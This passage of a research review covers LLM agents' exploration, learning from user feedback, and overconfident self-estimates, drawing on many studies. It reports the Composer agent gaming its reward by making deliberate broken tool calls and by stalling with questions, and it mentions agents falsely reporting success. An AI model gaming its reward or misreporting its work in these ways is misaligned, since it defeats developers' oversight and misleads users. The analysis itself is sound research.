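Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and newer models handle simple bandits better. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three newer models on three actions with fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so trying each action once was enough to find the best. Only the names of the actions varied. The table gives regret for a version about recommending clothes. A regret of 0 means always choosing the best action, and 1 means always choosing the worst.

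| | Meaningless names | Misleading ranks | Misleading descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When the actions had meaningless names, Qwen3 and Gemini matched UCB. When the names were misleading ranks, the action called "Highest" gave the lowest reward, and OLMo chose it every time. Because it never tried "Lowest", it kept receiving a reward of 25 and got no feedback showing that 75 was available. The researchers attribute this to associations between words and rewards that the models learned in pretraining. When these associations were accurate, the models did better than UCB because they could pick the best action without trying the others.

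The models also explored much more when Austin and colleagues made the payoffs negative (−25, −50 and −75) but kept the gaps between the actions the same. A payoff of 25 looks acceptable until you have seen 75, while a negative payoff is a sign that something is wrong. These results come from only ten runs per condition, but some of the differences are very large.

Real measurements are also noisy, so an agent has to decide when to repeat one. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed budget of simulated laboratory tests, in which a high reading could mean a good candidate or luck. Three models spent most of their budget retesting candidates, while another trusted single readings on one of the simulated problems. On that problem, all five made a worse final choice than a basic scripted strategy did. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced the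 retesting, and on real protein data it helped two of them choose much better. The models that retested too much had apparently run short of new candidates to propose, and more feedback wouldn't fix that.

In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple scripted strategies also beat the models on every task and with every budget. In one task, the agent had to find the highest point of an unknown curve by asking for its height at places the agent chose. Qwen2.5-7B often found a small peak early and used most of its remaining questions nearby.

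*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used a different decision task with made-up data and split newer models' regret into a part from wrong beliefs and a part from choosing badly given those beliefs. GPT-5.5's regret was 0.029 without reasoning, of which 0.022 came from bad choices. With medium reasoning, its regret was 0.005, with none of it from bad choices. The gap that Schmied and colleagues found between calculating and acting had closed, at least on this task. On a harder version, GPT-5.5's regret with reasoning was 0.021, mostly from wrong beliefs.

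Longer tasks give an agent more chances to ignore what it finds. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined how agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open-weight OpenAI model worked through scientific problems. Agents left a result unused in 68% of the records and never revised a belief in 71%. Some of the tasks only required following a procedure, which may leave little to revise, but agents still left a result unused in 60% of the records for tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models studied, also labelled the records, so these percentages depend partly on its judgement.

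An agent can also respond to an outcome in its context without weighing it properly. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, asked Llama-3.1-70B to estimate its opponent's cards in poker and compared its estimates with the correct probabilities. Its updates were three to six times too large and had almost no correlation (about 0.06) with the strength of the evidence. Llama-3.1-70B is an older model, and GPT-5.5's low regret suggests that newer ones do better.

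### Training on users' responses

Everything an agent learns in its context disappears when the session ends, unless someone stores it or trains on it. So Richard Sutton's objection that models in use don't learn from surprise applies less to systems whose developers keep retraining them.

One such system is Composer, a coding agent from the company behind Cursor Tab. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards and updates all the weights. The company then tests the new version for unexpected regressions and deploys it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison between versions, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

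Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the edit is still there, it has passed the programmer's first inspection, which is better evidence that the edit is good than a passing build. As with Cursor Tab, a fault that appears months later is too late to affect the reward. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, where users will give feedback less often but will judge a complete result.

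Composer's developers argue that real users make it harder for a model to game its reward without being caught, since people trying to get work done will notice. Composer still found two ways to do so. One exploited the developers' practice of discarding examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call. When the agent was likely to fail at a task, it learned to make a broken call on purpose so the failure wouldn't count. Suppose the reward is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. If the agent has a 30% chance of success, the expected reward is −0.4 for an honest attempt and 0 for a broken call. A broken call has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is below half. Failures were also missing for the agent that heard only from satisfied customers, but here the agent itself caused the omission.

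The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The developers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. In both cases, the agent was avoiding a measurement of its work, and someone had to watch a separate measure to notice.

Simpler systems train on whether the user accepts a suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a demonstration in which a code-completion tool records an acceptance when the programmer presses Tab, and a rejection if they type something else or ten seconds pass. The tool therefore records a rejection if the programmer stops to answer the phone, and an acceptance even if they find a mistake in the suggestion and delete it a minute later.

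Whether programmers accept a code suggestion depends on its timing as well as its quality. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) reports that programmers accepted 4.9% of suggestions when these appeared immediately, 15.4% when the system waited a fixed time, and 18.6% when it adjusted the wait to the programmer's behaviour. The three versions ran one after another, so other changes may have contributed, but a threefold increase is hard to attribute to better code when the developers had changed the timing. A model rewarded for acceptance could therefore increase its reward substantially by learning when programmers are willing to look at suggestions.

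### Storing results in memory

A stored memory can change an agent's later decisions without changing the model's weights. *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (2026) describes a memory for coding agents that learns which stored items to retrieve. When feedback arrives late, the software looks for the earlier retrieval that the feedback most likely concerns and estimates how reliable the match is. It then updates the rule for selecting items, unless it found no match or has already counted that feedback.

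The signal can be a programmer's explicit verdict or something the software infers from how the problem ended. An inferred signal can be closer to the real outcome than a keystroke because the software can wait to see what happens. In principle, a bug report three months later could affect what the agent reads before its next edit. But by then many people may have changed the code, and the software could easily credit or blame the wrong item. Learning which items are useful is also a bandit problem, since feedback arrives only for the items that the agent retrieved.

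Another approach is to ask the user directly for feedback. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), the agent receives one score and one comment after each task, both from a simulated user. To test the effect of poor feedback, the researchers made 20%, 50% or 80% of the comments misleading but left the scores unchanged. In a separate test, they withheld all feedback on a random half of the tasks.

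Real users don't skip feedback at random, and some will give a high score because they believe the agent's false report that a refund went through.

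## How well agents predict their own success, and how outcomes can correct them

An accurate probability of success would be more useful than an agent's report that a task is finished, because a user could accept work rated at 95% and inspect work rated at 60%. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents can estimate this probability accurately.

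GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The reference solutions average 107 changed lines across about four files. For each attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the project's files but couldn't see the test results.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

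Before the work began, the estimating agent had only the task description and the project. During the work it also had the record so far, and afterwards it had the finished patch (the proposed change to the code).

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
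| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Afterwards, asked whether the patch is correct | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Afterwards, asked to look for bugs first | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The estimates fell during the work and rose again once there was a finished patch to look at. They fell about as much in attempts that went on to succeed as in those that failed, and Claude's fell slightly more in the successful ones, so the drop doesn't appear to reflect growing awareness of trouble.

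The agents were more prone to overconfidence than to underconfidence. For failed attempts, 62% of the estimates put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while for successful attempts only 11% put it below 30%. An agent that answered 50% every time would have a Brier score of 0.25. The estimates made before and after the work all scored worse, from 0.26 for Claude after looking for bugs to 0.77 for Gemini before starting.

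The agents were also poor at ranking successful attempts above failed ones. Before the work began, the AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. After they saw the patch, it was 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. All three models ranked slightly worse with the extra information, but with 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, each of these differences could easily be chance. One agent gave a browser change a 45% chance beforehand because it didn't know the exact name of a setting. After reading a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

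### Asking for bugs

Asking the agent to look for problems before estimating the chance that a patch was correct lowered its estimates and raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. Sometimes the search uncovered the actual fault. One patch that failed was a one-line fix to a library catalogue. A reviewer asked to judge whether it was correct gave it an 85% chance, while one asked to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still drop the new field, and gave it 25%.

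For GPT, however, the request lowered the estimates by 11 percentage points on successful attempts and 12 on failed ones. Kaddour and colleagues could improve the averages much more cheaply with Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated estimates into probabilities:

recalibrated estimate = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × stated estimate + b))

The two numbers a and b come from attempts with known results. Using them reduced GPT's calibration error, the average gap between its estimates and its success rates, from 0.42 to 0.01. The error with the bug-finding prompt was 0.30. The error on new tasks would probably be somewhat larger than 0.01.

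A rising curve doesn't change the order of the estimates, so GPT's AUROC stayed at 0.58. If estimates barely separate successes from failures, calibrating them means moving nearly all of them close to the overall success rate, here 35%, so they give a user little help in choosing which patches to inspect.

The bug-finding prompt lowered Gemini's estimates by 18 points on failed attempts and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. Both models' estimates also ranked the attempts better, which recalibration alone could not have achieved. Neither difference was statistically significant.

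### Confidence at the last step

Agents that search the web rank their finished work much better. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five models hard research questions and up to 80 searches and page visits per attempt. The models reported their confidence at every step, and at the last step this confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, stated confidence and every measure based on token probabilities averaged 0.60 or less, and nine tenths of the way through, they were all still below 0.70.

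At the end of an attempt, stated confidence also predicted success better than every measure based on token probabilities, for all five models and all three sets of questions. But the models were far too confident. Halfway through, their confidence averaged 77%, and only 31% of those attempts succeeded. At the end, it still averaged 65%.

Li and colleagues think early confidence is a weak predictor of success because agents keep abandoning their current line of search. For example, one agent had to find a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It reported 70% confidence while searching for headmasters who became ambassadors, but soon gave up that search. Its confidence fell to 55% as it tried other combinations of clues, and reached 95% after it found the right man.

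On the set of questions where switches were most common, 87% of attempts contained at least one, with an average of 8.5. Confidence had almost no correlation with correctness before the last switch, but a correlation of 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it. Steps after the last switch are also nearer the end of the attempt, so switching may not be the only reason for the increase. Agents working in a computer terminal switched less often, presumably because their earlier commands had already changed the files. Their confidence halfway through predicted success with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78.

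It is better to let a search agent finish an attempt before deciding whether to restart it. For both models tested, restarting whenever the final confidence was below 90%, with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong, gave higher accuracy than interrupting an attempt whenever confidence dropped, and took a similar number of steps.

Search agents reached 0.85, far above the 0.51 to 0.58 for patch reviewers. One likely reason is that a search agent can check a candidate answer against the clues in the question, while the patch reviewers couldn't run the code. Terminal agents, which could run commands, reached 0.79 to 0.87 at the end of their attempts. The models and tasks also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

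GPT-5.1 was overconfident on a wider range of tasks. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tested three ways of asking the model how confident it was, across five settings that included online shopping, household chores and copies of real websites. Its stated confidence exceeded its success rate in all 15 combinations, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66. Under the simplest prompt, its final confidence ranked attempts well in online shopping (0.86) and household chores (0.85), but worse than chance on the copied websites (0.42).

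Matsnev also shows that a good AUROC can easily mislead. In the household game, failed attempts usually ran longer, so a score of one divided by the number of steps had an AUROC of at least 0.96, even though it didn't estimate anything. A confidence measure that happens to fall as an attempt gets longer will look informative for the same reason.

### Newer models

*AgentTime* (2026) asked newer models than those in these studies to predict their scores on the hidden tests of a programming benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points, and their predictions had little correlation with their results. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated its scores, sometimes predicting a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%.

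Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. But on one project, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol predicted about 70% and scored 7% and 14.5%, even though both recognised that the work had gone badly. Predicted scores can't be compared directly with probabilities of success, but Opus 5's usual underestimates show that a recent agent can err on the side of caution.

The gap was even larger in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled 10.3% of the problems. Its estimates had a Brier score of 0.351 (lower is better), while an estimate of 10% for every problem would have scored about 0.09. The model did tend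 to give higher estimates to the problems it went on to solve.

Part of this gap comes from letting the model choose which problems to attempt. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems, but estimates 60% for ten of them and about 4% for the rest. Its average estimate is correct. If it then attempts only the problems it rated above 50%, it will look overconfident by 50 percentage points. The same error appears when someone uses an agent's estimates to decide which jobs to give it.

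### Possible causes

A preference for their own work can't be the main reason models overestimate their success. Kaddour and colleagues had models judge their own and each other's patches on 25 tasks, and the estimates were too high in every pairing. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%.

Matsnev suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have committed to. Reviewers may also miss faults in a convincing patch when they aren't looking for them, as the results with the bug-finding prompt suggest. Both may contribute to the high estimates, but neither can explain the estimates made before any work, which were about as high as those made afterwards.

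The recalibration result suggests a simpler explanation for GPT's overconfidence, that its predictions assumed too high an overall success rate for tasks like these. People who build benchmarks choose tasks that current models often fail. An agent that solved 73% of the coding tasks people normally gave it, and predicted that same rate for hard and easy tasks alike, would be calibrated in ordinary use but badly overconfident on SWE-bench Pro. This explanation seems much less plausible for Gemini's 99%. Running the same agents on a sample of ordinary tasks would help settle the question.

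Pretraining may contribute to this overconfidence, since people often write up their successes and leave out their failures. But all these agents had also been through post-training, and base models are often well calibrated when they answer questions directly. None of the studies compared an agent with its own base model on the same tasks, so they can't show how much each stage contributes. Claude Opus 5's low predictions are also evidence against the view that next-token training makes overconfidence unavoidable.

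### Why the Brier score rewards the true probability

Whatever the cause, developers can train an agent's estimates on recorded results. Let p be the true probability of success given what the agent has in its context, and let c be the probability it states. If the attempt succeeds, the Brier penalty is (1 − c)², and if it fails, the penalty is c². The expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = c² − 2pc + p = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

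The last term doesn't depend on what the agent states. The term (c − p)² is zero when c = p and positive otherwise, so stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty. If the chance of success is 35%, the average penalty is 0.372 for stating 73% and 0.228 for stating 35%. The score can be applied without knowing p, because the penalty is calculated from only the stated probability and the result.

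If an agent is rewarded only for its estimates, it could get a perfect score by failing on purpose and stating 0%, because the remaining term, p(1 − p), is zero when success is impossible. Adding a reward of 1 for success removes that incentive. An agent that tries to succeed and gives an honest estimate then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, while one that fails on purpose earns 0.

### Scoring every step against the final result

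*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* combines the two rewards. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model played the household game ALFWorld, attempting each training task six times. With each action, it wrote the probability that the whole episode would succeed. Afterwards, each stated probability received a Brier score based only on whether that attempt succeeded.

The table compares the untrained agent with four versions trained on slightly different forms of this reward.

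| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that succeeded | 20.1% | 18.9% to 20.3% |
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| AUROC between attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| Success among the most confident tenth of early steps | 49% | 56% to 66% |

A control rewarded only for success and for writing its estimate in the right format had a calibration error of 0.43, so the improvement came from scoring the estimates. Much of the improvement was a general lowering of the estimates, from an average of 48% to between 8% and 16%. Successful episodes made up 20% of all episodes but only 5.7% of steps, because failed episodes contain more steps. A constant estimate of 5.7% would also have had almost no calibration error.

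The trained agents got better at ranking, but mainly by identifying which tasks they would fail. Suppose an agent succeeds in five of six attempts at an easy task and one of six at a hard task, and always states an 83% chance of success for the easy one and 17% for the hard one. Its AUROC across all twelve attempts is 0.83, but its AUROC within each task is only 0.5, because it gives the same estimate to the attempts that succeed and the attempts that fail.

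On ALFWorld, none of the four versions measurably improved at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Only 15 to 20 tasks had both successes and failures to compare, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. On a second text game, one version showed an improvement early in the episode, but it had disappeared by the end. An agent that recognises hard tasks can pass them to a person before wasting effort, but choosing the best of several patches for one bug requires comparing attempts at the same task.

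The form of the score mattered less than having one. In a separate experiment on recorded shopping episodes, six scores each raised the AUROC from 0.50 to between 0.82 and 0.88. One of them, the unsquared difference, rewards exaggeration. It can still produce a good ranking, since exaggerated estimates may be in the right order, but they aren't reliable as probabilities.

### Training on events that happen once

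Unlike a household task, which an agent can attempt six times, an election happens only once. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tried to train small Qwen models on forecasting questions that had already resolved, with pre-event versions of Wikipedia articles. This worked less well than training on market prices, and Levy attributes this to chance in how the events turned out.

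Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and one forecaster says 60% while another says 50%. The better forecaster's Brier penalty is lower by 0.09 if the event happens and higher by 0.11 if it doesn't. The average advantage is 0.6 × 0.09 − 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after nearly 400 such questions. On any single question that resolves "yes", training rewards a forecast of 100% most.

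Levy tested how much this noise matters on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. He randomly replaced each answer with 100 or 0, using the answer as the percentage chance of 100, so an answer of 30 had a 30% chance of becoming 100. He then trained a model on these results and compared it with a model trained on the true answers and one rewarded only for its format. Depending on the random draws, one run ended closer to the model trained on the true answers and another closer to the model rewarded only for format.

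His most successful method used prices from the prediction market Polymarket, where a contract that pays $1 if an event happens might trade at 60 cents. He used the price as the target probability for each of the 512 most traded questions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then came closer to the market's prices than Claude Sonnet 3.5, a much larger model from 2024.

This is imitation again, and the test measured agreement with the market rather than with what happened. Imitating the market may still be useful because traders lose money when they are wrong, so prices carry information about outcomes, much as Leela's chosen moves carried information about which positions win. But training a model only to match prices doesn't reward it for correcting the market's mistakes, and there is no market price for whether a particular patch will break. For decisions like that, developers need either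 repeated attempts or many recorded results.

### Feedback that compares possible outcomes

Outcome frequencies can be hard to collect, so a developer might ask for something easier: show a judge two descriptions of what could have happened and ask which is closer to what did. The usual way to train on such comparisons is the Bradley–Terry loss,

−log [ p(winner) / (p(winner) + p(loser)) ]

where p is the model's probability for each description. Developers use closely related losses to train chat models on people's preferences. Even with a perfectly truthful judge, this loss can teach the wrong probabilities.

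For example, a robot pushes a cube that ends up on the left half the time and on the right half the time, never in the middle. When the judge compares "left" with "right", each wins half the time. "Middle" also wins half its comparisons with "left", because it is nearer to the actual outcome whenever the cube goes right, and the same holds in reverse for "right". The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives all three equal probability, which puts 33% on an outcome that never happens. Training on more comparisons would only bring the model's estimate closer to 33%.

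*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect of this size in a simulated robot push with twelve possible outcomes. The researchers knew the true probabilities because they had run every combination of friction, delay and measurement error in their simulation. At first, their language model's estimates of the probability of an accident were off by an average of only 2.4 percentage points on layouts it had not seen. Training on comparisons then moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the given situation.

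Training directly on the outcomes left almost no probability there. So did training on the same comparisons with a loss that included the judge's rule for choosing a winner. The comparisons therefore contained enough information, and the error came from the Bradley–Terry loss. The model trained with that loss still nearly always gave its highest probability to the right outcome, so a test of its top prediction would have missed the error.

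The robot was supposed to push only when the estimated chance of an accident was at most 23%. After training on comparisons, it wrongly refused in about 13% of situations, up from 1.7%. Shi and colleagues could undo most of this harm by choosing a new threshold, but that required the true outcomes that comparisons were meant to replace. When they removed four physically impossible outcomes from the list, about 29 points of probability were still misplaced, but this did little harm to decisions.

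The experiments used one small model and one task. The argument about the loss doesn't depend on either, but how much it matters for chat models is an open question. The argument might help explain why the Mistral model trained on preferred answers was much worse calibrated than the version trained on demonstrations, though nobody has tested this.

### A separate controller for beliefs

Developers can also leave the agent's estimates alone and correct them outside the model. The coordinating software that Papamarkou and colleagues propose, which they call a controller, updates its stored probability by Bayes' rule after each message:

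new belief in y ∝ old belief in y × P(message | y)^α

Here y is success or failure, α is the weight of the source, and P(message | y) comes from records of past tasks.

Suppose a coding agent succeeds on 35% of tasks. The records show that it reports "done" in 95% of its successes and 85% of its failures. They also show that 90% of the successful patches pass a certain test, as do 20% of the failed ones. With α = 1, and if the test result doesn't depend on the report once we know whether the patch works, the report gives

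0.35 × 0.95 / (0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.85) = 0.3325 / 0.885 = 38%

and a passed test then gives

0.3325 × 0.90 / (0.3325 × 0.90 + 0.5525 × 0.20) = 0.299 / 0.410 = 73%

If the patch fails the test instead, the probability drops to 7%. The agent's report of success hardly changes the probability because the agent makes it almost as often when it has failed. These percentages are invented, but *Confident and Wrong* (2026) supports the general pattern. It found that coding agents reliably submit patches that fail the tests, and that, of GPT-5 and Gemini, the model that submits more often succeeds less often.

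The controller can also calculate whether a test is worth running. Suppose a working patch is worth $100 and merging a broken one costs $100. If the patch has a 38% chance of working, merging it would lose money on average, so without the test the best choice is to reject it and earn nothing. The test will pass 46% of the time, and merging after a pass earns an average of $46. The test is therefore worth about $21 per patch, and the controller should run it if it costs less than that.

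Repeated evidence is harder to handle. If a controller asked the agent ten times whether it was done and treated ten identical answers as independent, its estimated probability would rise from 35% to 62%, even though nine of the answers added no information. Setting α to 0.1 for each answer would give all ten the combined weight of one. Using different models doesn't guarantee independence either. On 87% of tasks in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure before starting work, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

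The records also go out of date. If developers trained the agent to pass that test, and 80% of its failed patches then passed it, a pass would raise the probability of success only to 40%. A controller using the old records would still calculate 73%.

### Objections and alternatives

One objection to the proposal by Papamarkou and colleagues is that good prompts and simple workflows already manage agents well, and that there is little evidence that the lack of explicit probabilities holds agents back. They accept this for short tasks where mistakes are easy to fix, but expect it to stop being true as tasks get longer and errors do more harm. Their paper describes designs and doesn't test a complete system, so it can't show when prompts and simple workflows stop being enough.

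Another objection to a separate controller is that reinforcement learning and bandit algorithms can learn good decisions without storing a belief. But a stored probability lets the same system adapt to new trade-offs, or decide to call a person, without relearning its whole policy. This seems to justify a separate controller when the trade-offs change often, though the case is weaker when they are stable and the system can practise on thousands of similar tasks.

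A more ambitious alternative is to train the model to track its own uncertainty. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent into two models. One writes a list of claims about the environment, each labelled from "confirmed" to "unknown", and the other uses that list, the goal and the latest observation to choose actions. With a three-billion-parameter model, this raised average success across three text games to 72.8%, compared with 58.3% for the best version trained to act directly. With a newer four-billion-parameter model, the gain was about 5 points.

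The labels also became more accurate as an episode went on, with the Brier score falling from 0.40 to 0.28. But they describe things like which room the agent is in, not whether the task will succeed. Training them required checking the claims against the true state of the game, and that kind of information is rarely available outside games.

Good estimates help only if the agent acts on them, and small models often don't. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, had models state a probability and then choose whether to act, given the costs of each mistake. The expected costs are equal at

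p* = cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of failing to act)

If helping a student who doesn't need it costs $100 and an avoidable dropout costs $1,000, the college should help whenever the chance of dropping out is above 9.1%. Fine-tuning made the models' choices follow their own stated probabilities much more often, including on subjects left out of training.

The models were trained to match probabilities they had already given, not recorded outcomes, so the training made them consistent without adding any information about outcomes. If merging a broken patch is as bad as rejecting a working one, an agent should merge only patches with more than a 50% chance of working. A perfectly consistent agent that states 73% for patches with a 35% chance of working will merge all of them.
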